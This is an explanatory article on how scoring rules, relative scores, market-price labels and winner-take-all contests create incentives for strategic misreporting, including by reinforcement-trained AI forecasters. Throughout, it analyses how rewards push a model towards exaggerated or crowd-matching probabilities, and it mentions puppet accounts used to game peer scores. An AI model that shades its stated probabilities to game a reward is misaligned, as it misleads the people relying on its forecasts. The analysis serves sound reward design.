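# Strategic misreporting under relative and time-weighted scoring when training AI forecasters

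## What makes a forecasting reward truthful

Developers can train a language model to forecast much as they train it to solve mathematics problems. They ask it for the probability of an event, then reward it based on its answer and the outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using a fairly small model, 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and news headlines that predated each forecast. The model wrote out its reasoning and ended with a single probability. For a forecast of 80%, the reward was −0.04 if the event happened and −0.64 if it did not.

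Whether a model learns to state the probability that its information supports depends on the scoring formula. Under some formulas, a forecaster scores best on average by reporting what it believes. Under others, it can score better with a number that is more extreme, more cautious or closer to what everyone else has said, and drifting towards that number is called strategic misreporting. This matters in practice because contests, forecasting platforms and training set-ups often depart from the textbook score by ranking forecasters against one another, giving the whole prize to the winner, or giving early forecasts more weight.

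A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The rule is proper if, under the forecaster's belief, no report has a higher expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this definition. The distinction matters because a rule that gives every report the same score is proper, but it gives the forecaster no reason to report q.

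Incentive compatibility is a broader idea than strict properness. Economists call a system of payments or prizes incentive-compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best choice. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) require this to hold whatever a forecaster expects the others to report. Strict properness is enough to ensure honest reporting is best for a lone forecaster that receives its own score, but it may not be enough when forecasters compete for prizes.

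The worry is older than the theory. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote at the US Weather Bureau about forecasters who found it easier to analyse the scoring than the weather. Brier's phrase for this was "playing the system", and the paper proposed a score that would make it pointless. In its worked example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster with no ability to tell the occasions apart does best by putting 30% on rain every time, for an average penalty of 0.42. Putting 20% on it every time costs 0.44. Flatly ruling out rain, which is right seven times in ten, costs 0.60. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so these values are double those of the one-square version now usual for yes/no questions.)

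### The Brier and log scores

For a yes/no question the Brier score is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, so a developer who wants a reward reverses the sign or subtracts the score from 1. Readers of the literature have to check the sign each time: Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, while most later work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats lower ones as better. A forecaster with belief q who reports p expects a penalty of

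q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q, so only the honest report is optimal.

The log score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Its expected value and the slope of that value as p changes are

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with slope (q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is positive for every report below q and negative for every report above it, so the peak is again at q.

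The table gives expected scores for several reports when the forecaster's belief is 80%. The last column uses a rule that looks just as reasonable, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

| Report | 1 − Brier score | Log score | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.830 | −0.526 | 0.620 |
| 80% | 0.840 | −0.500 | 0.680 |
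| 90% | 0.830 | −0.545 | 0.740 |
| 99% | 0.804 | −0.929 | 0.794 |
| 100% | 0.800 | −∞ | 0.800 |

The first two columns peak at 80%, while the third keeps rising to 100%. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose own scores derive from the log score, makes the same point with a fair die. Under the naive rule, someone who knows that a six has a one in six chance earns 0.72 on average by reporting that probability and 0.80 by reporting 5%.

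Small departures from an honest forecast also lower the expected score only slightly. Under the Brier score, exaggerating by ten percentage points lowers the score by 0.01 on average, while the score for an honest 80% forecast differs by 0.60 depending on whether the answer is yes or no. A forecaster therefore needs scores on a great many questions to notice that it exaggerates, and a small extra reward for exaggerating can outweigh the loss. The log score penalizes exaggeration much more heavily near 0% and 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses a further 2.3 if it is wrong.

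These two rules belong to an infinite family. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score of an honest report, plotted against the belief q, is a strictly convex curve. For the negative Brier score that curve is −q(1 − q), which is lowest at 50%. Every rule in the family gives the honest report the highest expected score, but the rules can rank two wrong reports differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true probability is 70% and two forecasters report 90% and 51%. The 51% report does better in expectation under the Brier score, while the 90% report does better under the spherical score, another strictly proper rule.

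### Four operations on a score

Most payment schemes for forecasters start from a strictly proper score and then modify it. Adding or subtracting a quantity that the forecaster cannot influence does not change which report is best. If the payment is S(p, x) + c, where c may depend on the outcome x or on other people's forecasts but not on the report p, then the expected payment is the expected score plus an amount that is the same for every report. Witkowski and colleagues rely on this when they subtract other forecasters' scores. The condition is easy to overlook, though, and it fails if a forecast can influence what others report or the event itself, because c then depends indirectly on p.

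Multiplying by a positive number is harmless too, as long as the number doesn't depend on the outcome or the forecaster's report. The Baseline score on Metaculus combines both operations for yes/no questions. It adds ln 2 to the log score, so that a report of 50% scores zero, and multiplies the result by 100/ln 2, so that a report of 100% on the correct outcome would score 100. If the forecaster believes the probability is 80%, the expected Baseline score is +24 for a report of 70%, +28 for 80%, +21 for 90% and −34 for 99%. These values are very different from the log scores in the table, but reporting 80% still gives the highest expected score.

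Applying a nonlinear curve to the score, however, can reward misreporting. Suppose a developer squares the reward 1 − (p − x)² to spread out the good forecasts. The same slope calculation as before gives a best report of 3q − 1 instead of q, or the nearer end of the scale when 3q − 1 falls outside it. A forecaster whose belief is 60% now maximises its expected reward by reporting 80%, and one whose belief is two thirds or more does so by reporting 100%. A curve that flattens towards the top, such as a square root, pulls reports towards 50%.

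*Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) offers a proof that only transformations of the form aS + b, with a > 0, preserve properness. This claim is too strong for a single yes/no question. If B is the Brier score, then ln(1 − √B) is the log score, so a nonlinear transformation turns one strictly proper rule into another. Such exceptions require a carefully chosen function, and they don't help when someone applies a nonlinear function to a total over many questions, because the best report on one question then generally depends on how the forecaster expects to do on the rest.

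The log score has no lower limit, so developers sometimes bend it by clipping it at a floor. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training forecasting agents, shows the effect of a floor set at a probability of 0.1%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance gets the same penalty if it happens whether they report 0.05% or zero, but scores slightly higher with zero if it doesn't. This gives them a tiny incentive to report false certainty. Metaculus instead limits the reports themselves to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so this forecaster's best available report is 0.1%.

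A forecaster's risk aversion can also distort a strictly proper reward. A risk-averse person values the hundredth point less than the first, so the report that maximizes their expected utility can differ from the one that maximizes their expected payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) analyzes this problem for a standard form of risk aversion. A payment rule keeps reports honest exactly when the payments, converted into the forecaster's utility, form a proper score. A designer who knew the forecaster's utility function could therefore build its inverse into the payments, but in practice designers rarely know it.

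The remaining operation looks innocent and does a lot of damage. It multiplies the score by a weight that depends on what happened. Let q(k) be the forecaster's probability for outcome k, and w(k) the weight that applies if k occurs. The expected payment for a report p is

Σ q(k) w(k) S(p, k).

Write W for the sum of all the products q(j)w(j), and r(k) for q(k)w(k)/W. The numbers r(k) add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the expected payment equals

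W × Σ r(k) S(p, k).

Suppose a forecaster with belief q is rewarded with a strictly proper score S, multiplied by a positive weight w(k) when outcome k occurs. The forecaster's expected reward is W times the expected score of someone whose belief is r, where W is the sum of q(j)w(j) over all outcomes j, and r(k) = q(k)w(k)/W. Because W does not depend on the report and S is strictly proper, the forecaster's only best report is r.

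Suppose the forecaster again believes "yes" has an 80% chance, but a "no" counts double. The weighted probabilities are 0.8 × 1 for "yes" and 0.2 × 2 for "no", which sum to 1.2, so the best report is 0.8/1.2, about 67%. Under the Brier score, the expected weighted penalty is 0.288 for the honest 80% report and 0.267 for the 67% misreport. The log score also makes 67% the best report, because the argument requires only that S be strictly proper.

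*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studies the extreme case in which only disasters count. If ordinary outcomes have zero weight, the best-scoring report puts all its probability on disaster. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster used all the available information and another deliberately predicted 2.5 standard deviations too high. Across all cases, the average log penalty was 1.22 for the informed forecaster and 5.90 for the biased one. Across only the highest 5% of outcomes, the penalties were 2.30 and 1.88, so the biased forecaster scored better. The public applies a similar test when it judges economists only after a crash and seismologists only after an earthquake.

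A reward can emphasize the outcomes that matter and still be truthful. For a question with several options, it can weight each option's squared error, as long as the weights don't depend on which option comes true. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the scoringrules software library, describes this extension. The reward stays truthful because each squared error is still smallest, on average, at the honest probability.

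Designers tend to introduce outcome-dependent weights without noticing, often by dividing scores. If an organiser divides each forecaster's score by the sum of everyone's scores, the divisor can differ between outcomes, and Witkowski and colleagues warn that this biases reports towards the less likely outcome. Meteorologists' skill scores divide the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery call these scores generally improper, though for the Brier version the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Training algorithms that divide rewards by their spread can have the same problem, as can questions that may end early.

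### What training does to the report

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. It may reason differently and give a different forecast each time it is asked the same question. Each sampled answer is called a rollout, and its reward is the score it earns. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is commonly the average reward over several rollouts on the same question. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

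Suppose four rollouts report 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Their advantages are as follows.

| Report | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average if such events happen 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 |

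Any single outcome pushes the model away from the truthful forecast of 80%. If the event happens, training favours 90%, and if it does not, training favours 60%. Training settles on 80% only over many questions with comparable evidence.

Subtracting the baseline here is harmless even though it includes the rollout's own reward. With G rollouts, a reward minus the group average equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between that reward and the average of the other rewards. Subtracting the average of the others is harmless, and so is multiplying by (G − 1)/G, which is three quarters in this example. Ye and colleagues prove the matching result for the expected training update.

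Training can teach a model to misreport even if the model doesn't intend to mislead, doesn't know the scoring formula, and has no private estimate to conceal. Suppose a model faces questions where the event happens 80% of the time. If reporting 95% gets a higher average reward than reporting 80%, training makes reports of 95% more common. Here, a model's "belief" is the probability that its evidence supports, and a misreport is "strategic" when the reward favours it.

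The ordinary right-or-wrong reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) observes that a model maximizes its expected reward under this rule by putting all the probability on one option. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the result as an incentive to guess when uncertain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies one remedy, in which the model states its confidence in its answer and developers add a proper score for that confidence to the reward. *SanSi* instead subtracts the stated probability from the right-or-wrong reward, which makes the expected update follow half the Brier score. In three training runs, the method's calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was between 0.064 and 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy.

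### Evidence, silence and timing

Under a strictly proper reward, a forecaster maximizes its expected reward only by reporting the probability it believes, given what it knows. Separate incentives affect how much information it gathers, whether it answers and when.

Ye and colleagues split an agent's expected shortfall into two parts. The information gap comes from the difference between the probability supported by all the material available at the time and the probability supported by what the agent has read. The reporting gap comes from the difference between the probability supported by what the agent has read and the probability it reports. Suppose the articles an agent has read support 70%, and one more would move that to 90% or 50% with equal chance. Skipping the article adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty, and reporting 80% instead of 70% adds another 0.01. The score penalises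 both gaps, but only the second is a misreport. Because reading the article would improve the expected score by only 0.04, an agent will stop reading if the effort outweighs that gain, but it will still report honestly.

The two gaps can be measured separately, though only roughly. Training reduced the AlphaBet agent's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions from March to May 2026 (this version of the score sums over all options, so the worst possible score is 2). Ye and colleagues then took the articles that the model had retrieved before and after training and had several models forecast from each set. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. When the same model forecast from both sets, the articles retrieved after training improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the measured gain therefore came after the search, although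 the 0.06 reflects better reasoning about the evidence as well as better-stated probabilities. Another version of the same base model, trained on articles already chosen for it, made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Ye and colleagues suspect that having less evidence hurt its forecasts.

Adding a constant to the score of every forecast doesn't change which forecast is best, but it can change whether giving a forecast is better than giving none. Under the negative Brier score, a forecaster who honestly reports a belief of q expects to score −q(1 − q), which is below zero for any uncertain event. If giving no forecast scored zero, the forecaster would do better to give none. Adding 1 to the score of every forecast reverses this. In training, Turtel and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer without a readable probability. In evaluation, they gave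 such answers a penalty of 0.25, the same as for a guess of 50%. With that penalty, an honest forecast has a better expected score than no forecast, except at a belief of exactly 50%, where the two are equal.

Averaging scores over time also leaves the honest forecast as the best one to have in place at each moment, provided that the weight of each day does not depend on the outcome. Metaculus averages scores over the life of a question and counts the time before a forecaster's first prediction as zero. In its example, a five-day question resolves yes, and a forecaster has no prediction on the first day, 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. Forecasters who expect to score above zero gain by starting sooner, while those whose honest belief is 50% expect a Baseline score of exactly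 zero and gain nothing by starting sooner. To keep the weights independent of the outcome, Metaculus keeps counting zeros up to the scheduled close when a question ends early.

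## Scores measured against other forecasters

A raw score is a poor guide to skill because some questions are much harder than others. Platforms and benchmarks therefore often subtract what other forecasters scored on the same question. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain gives the difference in difficulty as a strong reason for Metaculus's decision to rank tournament forecasters by relative score. In the example, a forecaster has answered 30 questions, averaging +40 on the Baseline score and +20 relative to other forecasters. The tournament then adds five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and everyone gives the right answer 99.9%. The forecaster's Baseline total rises from 1,200 to 1,700, while the relative total stays at 600.

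### The peer score

A peer score is a forecaster's score minus the average score of the other forecasters on the same question. Metaculus uses the natural log score and multiplies the difference by 100. If three forecasters report 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their peer scores are about −46, 4 and 42.

| Report | Log score × 100 if the event happens | Peer score if it happens | Log score × 100 if it does not | Peer score if it does not |
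|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −69 | −46 | −69 | +106 |
| 70% | −36 | +4 | −120 | +29 |
| 90% | −11 | +42 | −230 | −135 |

The peer scores sum to zero whatever the outcome. As with rollouts in training, subtracting the average of the other forecasters' scores is the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the whole group's average, and differences from a group's average always sum to zero.

Subtracting the rivals' average doesn't change which report is best for a forecaster, because its own report doesn't affect that average. If the middle forecaster in the table believes 70% and reports it, its expected peer score is +11.8. Reporting 90% instead would lower this to −3.6, a loss of 15.4 points, the same as under the log score alone. This holds whether or not the rivals are honest or well informed.

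This argument holds only if the forecaster cannot move the rivals' average. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out that someone could open puppet accounts and have them forecast badly. If the middle forecaster adds a puppet that reports 1%, its peer score when the event happens rises from +4 to +144. The argument also assumes that the forecaster wants the highest expected score, rather than to finish first or to win a prize that grows with the square of the total score.

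*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes a payment scheme in which each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, plus any subsidy the sponsor offers. The payments always add up to the total subsidy, which can be zero, so the sponsor knows the total cost in advance, unlike with ordinary Brier rewards. The scheme therefore suits surveys with a fixed budget and bets among several people. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, a later paper on the same scheme, calls it proper and self-financing.

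Witkowski and colleagues restate a 2008 theorem by Lambert and co-authors about payment rules in which everyone stakes the same amount. The theorem applies to rules that always pay out the same total, treat forecasters alike, vary smoothly with their reports and make honesty optimal against any fixed set of rival reports. It also requires that a forecaster who raises its own expected payment never raises anyone else's. Any rule that meets these conditions must pay each forecaster an equal share plus its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

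Without a subsidy, people need another reason to take part, such as expecting to outscore a rival. Under the Brier version, a forecaster who believes q expects to beat a rival who reports r by (q − r)². If two forecasters believe 70% and 90%, and neither thinks the other knows anything useful, each expects to gain 0.04 at the other's expense, which can't be true for both. If their combined information supports 80%, for instance, they are equally far off and neither has an advantage.

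### A median or a market price as the benchmark

Before the peer score, Metaculus tournaments used a Relative score, which compared a forecaster's log score with the log score of the median of everyone else's predictions. Honesty is still optimal, because the median leaves out the forecaster's own prediction, but the scores no longer sum to zero. In the example above, the medians of the other two reports are 80%, 70% and 60%. On the same scale as the peer scores, the three Relative scores add up to −6 if the event happens and −47 if it does not.

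The choice of benchmark matters because a crowd's combined forecast usually beats most of its members. With the Brier score and a simple average, the members' average penalty equals the penalty of their average forecast plus the variance of their forecasts. In the example, the penalty for the average forecast of 70% is 0.027 lower than the three members' average penalty, whatever the outcome. A newcomer who knows nothing could submit 70% and gain that advantage if scored against the members' average penalty, but would score zero if scored against the crowd's combined forecast.

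AI benchmarks can use a market price in the same way. In Foresight Arena, AI agents forecast Polymarket questions, and an agent's Alpha Score is the Brier penalty of the market price minus the agent's own. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports 80% when the market price implies 60%. If the event happens, the market's penalty is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent scores +0.12. If it does not, the agent scores −0.28. The agent's expected score is +0.04 if the true probability is 80% and −0.04 if it is 60%. An agent that copies the price always scores zero. As with the peer score, honesty is optimal as long as the agent and its owner do not trade heavily enough to shift the market price before the deadline.

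*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, shows that a plain Brier score can hide a forecaster's failure to improve on the market price. On one set of market questions, the best language-model forecaster in an earlier benchmark had a penalty of 0.109. It would have done better by repeating the market price in its prompt, which had a penalty of 0.096. The AIA system, which also had access to prices, had a penalty of 0.075. As Alpha Scores, the two forecasters' results would be −0.013 and +0.021.

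Edges of that size take many forecasts to establish. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent that typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points needs about 350 resolved forecasts before a true edge of 0.02 is likely to reach statistical significance, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. Their published leaderboard came from a simulation, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey, still listed the live results as pending in August.

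### Dividing instead of subtracting

An organiser with one prize might hold a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Dividing by the sum makes the chances add up to one, but it also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, because the sum depends on the outcome.

An example in the appendix to Witkowski and colleagues scores two forecasters by 1 minus the Brier penalty. The first forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and knows the rival will report 100%.

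- **Reporting 50%:** If the event happens, the forecaster scores 0.75 and the rival 1, so the forecaster's chance of the prize is 0.75/1.75, or 3/7. If it doesn't, the rival scores zero and the forecaster is certain to win. The overall chance is 5/7, about 71%.
- **Reporting 80%:** If the event happens, the chance is 0.96/1.96, or 24/49. If it doesn't, the forecaster is again certain to win. The overall chance is 73/98, about 74%.

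If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster wins the whole prize with any report below 100%, so it loses nothing by moving closer to the rival's prediction. Its chance of winning keeps rising towards 75% as its report approaches 100%.

When the rival's report is more moderate, the same lottery can reward a forecaster for reporting a less extreme probability than it believes. Suppose both forecasters believe 80% and the rival reports it. Reporting 80% honestly gives the first forecaster a 50% chance of the prize, and reporting 70% gives it 50.7%. If the event doesn't happen, both scores are low, so the same gain in score raises the forecaster's chance of winning by more than it would if the event happened. A forecaster therefore needs to guess its rivals' reports to know which way to misreport.

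### When rivals know something useful

Theorists have tested competitive scoring rules under two assumptions about what forecasters believe. The simpler one is that a forecaster treats rivals' reports as fixed numbers that carry no information about the event, which suits a bet between people who have agreed to disagree. But most forecasters would change their minds at least a little on seeing what well-informed rivals had reported. Witkowski and colleagues therefore require honesty to be optimal in that case too, and they show that some rules pass the simpler test but fail theirs.

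The example uses four forecasters and an event that starts with a 50% chance. One is an expert whose private evidence points to the correct outcome 80% of the time, and the other three are novices whose evidence does so 70% of the time. The payment rule compares the forecasters in pairs and multiplies each difference in score by a factor that grows with the probabilities the other two report.

If the reports were fixed, the factor would be a constant and do no harm. But the novices tend to report higher probabilities when the event is going to happen. The expert therefore expects a factor of 0.6 if it happens and about 0.448 if it doesn't. This is an outcome-dependent weight, and an expert who believes 80% does best by reporting

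(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.448) ≈ 84.3%.

The expert gains by exaggerating even though it knows it is the best-informed forecaster in the group. Kilgour and Gerchak's rule avoids this problem because it only subtracts the rivals' scores from a forecaster's own score, without multiplying that score by anything that depends on theirs.

### Which questions forecasters answer

Relative scores, like plain scores, can reward honest reporting and still influence which questions people answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier penalty of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Comparing forecasters with the crowd removes much of this bias towards easy questions, since the crowd faces the same uncertainty, but it encourages forecasters to choose questions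 on which the crowd is wrong. If the crowd's forecast is b and the true probability is q, a forecaster who knows q expects to beat the crowd by (b − q)².

Suppose the crowd puts an event at 5% and a forecaster knows it won't happen. A perfect forecast beats the crowd's score by only 0.05², or 0.0025 (Sempere and Lawsen print half that figure). Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by more than 0.05 on average, so even a perfect forecast on this question would lower their average. If the platform ranks people by their average relative score, good forecasters should skip the question.

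Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes that reason to skip, because any positive score raises the total. But if scores are measured against the average member of the crowd, a total also rewards people for submitting the crowd's combined forecast on every question. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus's old points leaderboard had done worse per question than the community prediction.

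Relative scoring also affects where forecasters put their effort, but only by changing which questions they choose to answer. Once a forecaster has committed to a question, moving from 20% to a correct 5% improves the expected Brier score by 0.0225, whether or not the crowd's score is subtracted. Suppose that researching a question takes effort worth 0.01 points to the forecaster, and that skipping it scores zero. If the score is relative to the crowd's, the research is worthwhile only when the forecaster expects to find the crowd wrong by more than about ten percentage points. This may be a sensible use of scarce attention, but it works badly for an organiser who wants independent checks on forecasts that already look right.

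There is less evidence from actual forecasters than there is theory. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that a statistical model can use this to estimate their ability. The pattern could equally reflect enthusiasm or a response to the scoring.

Organisers can require an answer to every question. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes another remedy, which is to use the community median for any question a forecaster skips and average the Brier scores over all questions. A forecaster then gains from even a small improvement on the median, but gets no reward for making the first forecast on a question.

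### The market price as a training label

A developer can also score forecasts against a market price instead of the outcome. The Alpha Score still uses the outcome to determine which forecast was better, and copying the price scores zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) instead used a reward that was highest when the model reported the market price. The reward was the expected log score, calculated as if the price were the event's true probability. If the price is 60% and the model's evidence supports 80%, reporting 60% scores −0.67 and reporting 80% scores −0.78.

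A model that can't see the price does best by reporting the price it expects, given its evidence. That matches its honest probability if the market is accurate and the price already reflects everything the model has read. In that case the price is a good label, much less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome.

Levy tested the effect of noise by training a small model on school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In the first method, Levy rewarded the model for getting close to the answer. In the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage chance, flipped a coin weighted to that chance, and rewarded the model according to the result. After 512 examples, the model solved about 75% of problems with the first method and 65% with the second.

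Levy then trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts on the same question. The trained models' average rewards were between −0.42 and −0.31, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training. These rewards measure agreement with the market, so they don't establish which model predicted events better. A few of the news summaries given to the models contained the price or something close to it, but Levy calculates that this could account for at most 0.039 of the gap.

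In a separate experiment, Levy trained models on actual outcomes, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. This is weak evidence against outcome rewards. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets dividing rewards by their spread in those runs, a step that other researchers had found to harm calibration. Turtel and colleagues also trained on outcomes, and their model learned to forecast.

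Xu et al. describe training on market prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. Prices provide frequent feedback, but they also reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes, and a model rewarded for matching them learns to reproduce any of these errors that it can predict. The reward is higher for reporting the market's probability than the model's own, even when the model has better evidence.

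## Contests in which only the top score wins

Most organisers add up forecasters' scores, rank the contestants and reward those at the top, rather than paying everyone in proportion to their scores. Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the team whose algorithm could best predict how users would rate films. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of superforecaster and paid for their travel to a conference. Witkowski and colleagues see good practical reasons for this, since one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and the organiser has only one payment to make.

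In a winner-take-all contest, a better score earns nothing unless it changes who finishes first. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, so it believes it has a 20% chance of winning. If it instead reports anything above 90%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance. Reporting 91% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.012 but quadruples its chance of winning.

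Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule would not help. Under all of them, including the Brier and log scores, when two contestants forecast one yes/no question, whoever reports the higher probability wins if the event happens, and the other wins if it doesn't. The 90% forecaster can also see this and answer a report of 91% with 92%. They keep raising their reports until both reach 100% and a coin toss decides the prize. Neither gains by reporting less, since the lower report wins only if the event doesn't happen. The organiser learns that both forecasters think the event is likely, but not how likely. A training method that rewards only the better of two rollouts creates the same incentive to exaggerate.

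### A bonus for beating a rival

Many forecasters care about their score as well as their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two such forecasters reporting on a single event. Each forecaster's utility combines a payment from a proper score with a bonus for being the better forecaster, and a parameter sets the balance. They found that a forecaster who wants to beat the other should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. They worked out the best response to an honest rival and the equilibrium when the rival also cares about rank.

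A simplified version shows where the exaggeration comes from. Suppose a forecaster with belief q puts weight w on winning and weight 1 − w on its score, which is 1 minus the Brier penalty. It has no idea what the rival will report, so it treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. (In Lichtendahl and Winkler's model, both forecasters' beliefs come from noisy observations of the same truth, so the rival's report is related to the outcome.) If the forecaster reports p, it beats the rival with probability p when the event happens and 1 − p when it doesn't. Its expected payoff is

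(1 − w)[1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)] + w[qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)],

which is highest at

p = q + (w / (1 − w)) × (q − ½),

or at the nearer end of the scale if this formula goes past it. With a weight of 20% on winning, a forecaster who believes 60% reports 62.5%, and one who believes 80% reports 87.5%. Anyone who believes 90% or more reports 100%. Only a belief of exactly 50% survives unchanged, because then neither side of the rival is a better place to be.

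Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this behaviour can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. In the simplified version, events reported at 87.5% happen 80% of the time. A decision-maker who understands the incentives can correct for this and recover calibrated probabilities, but needs to know how much each forecaster cares about winning. Even then, some information is lost, because a report of 100% might stand for a belief of 90% or of 99%.

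Exaggeration can improve a crowd's forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which, under a common model of shared and private information, the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. A simple average tends to be too cautious when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, and exaggeration offsets that. Witkowski and colleagues reply that the best aggregation methods, some of which make the average more extreme, consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports. An organiser who applies one of these more extreme methods to already exaggerated reports risks correcting for caution twice.

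### Why a different formula for the winner doesn't help

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot be strictly incentive compatible if it is deterministic, meaning that the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. An organiser therefore cannot solve the problem by switching to another deterministic rule for choosing the winner.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose there is one event and the rivals' reports are fixed. For each probability a forecaster might report, the contest's rules determine whether it wins if the event happens and whether it wins if the event doesn't. This gives four possible patterns, since the forecaster can win in both cases, in neither, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Because there are infinitely many probabilities to report, at least two of them, p and p′, must produce the same pattern. A forecaster who believes p then has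 the same chance of winning if it reports p′, so it has no incentive to prefer the honest report. The same argument works for m events, because there are 2^m possible outcomes and 2^(2^m) patterns, which is still a finite number.

The theorem rules out contests that make honesty strictly better than misreporting, but it allows contests in which misreporting never improves a forecaster's chance of winning. For example, a contest that always gives the prize to whoever comes first in the alphabet meets this weaker standard, although it doesn't reward accuracy either. The highest-score contest fails even the weaker standard, because the forecaster who believes 80% is more likely to win by reporting 91%.

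The theorem also sets a demanding standard, since it requires honesty to be best even for a forecaster who knows its rivals' reports exactly. If a forecaster is unsure what its rivals will report, its chance of winning changes gradually with its own report, as in the simplified bonus model. This can bring its best report close to its belief. An organiser can also create uncertainty by drawing the winner in a lottery.

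### Contestants who played to win

The best-documented case is an annual competition to forecast the March Madness college basketball tournament, run by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Each participant submits up to two sets of probabilities covering every possible pairing of teams. Andrew Landgraf won in 2017 and explained the method in an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote. Landgraf modelled each team's chance of winning each game and what competitors were likely to submit, then used both models to search for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize" (a place in the top five). Witkowski and colleagues see two problems for an organiser who wants good forecasts. The winning probabilities were not Landgraf's best estimates, and some of the effort that might have improved those estimates went into predicting other contestants.

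Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, cite Landgraf's win as a case of exaggeration, along with Scott Alexander's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a contest to predict the events of 2022. They conclude that winners have repeatedly reported more extreme probabilities to improve their chances. Winners' accounts show that skilled people do this, but they are weak evidence that it usually improves their chances, since contestants who exaggerate and lose are seldom asked about their methods.

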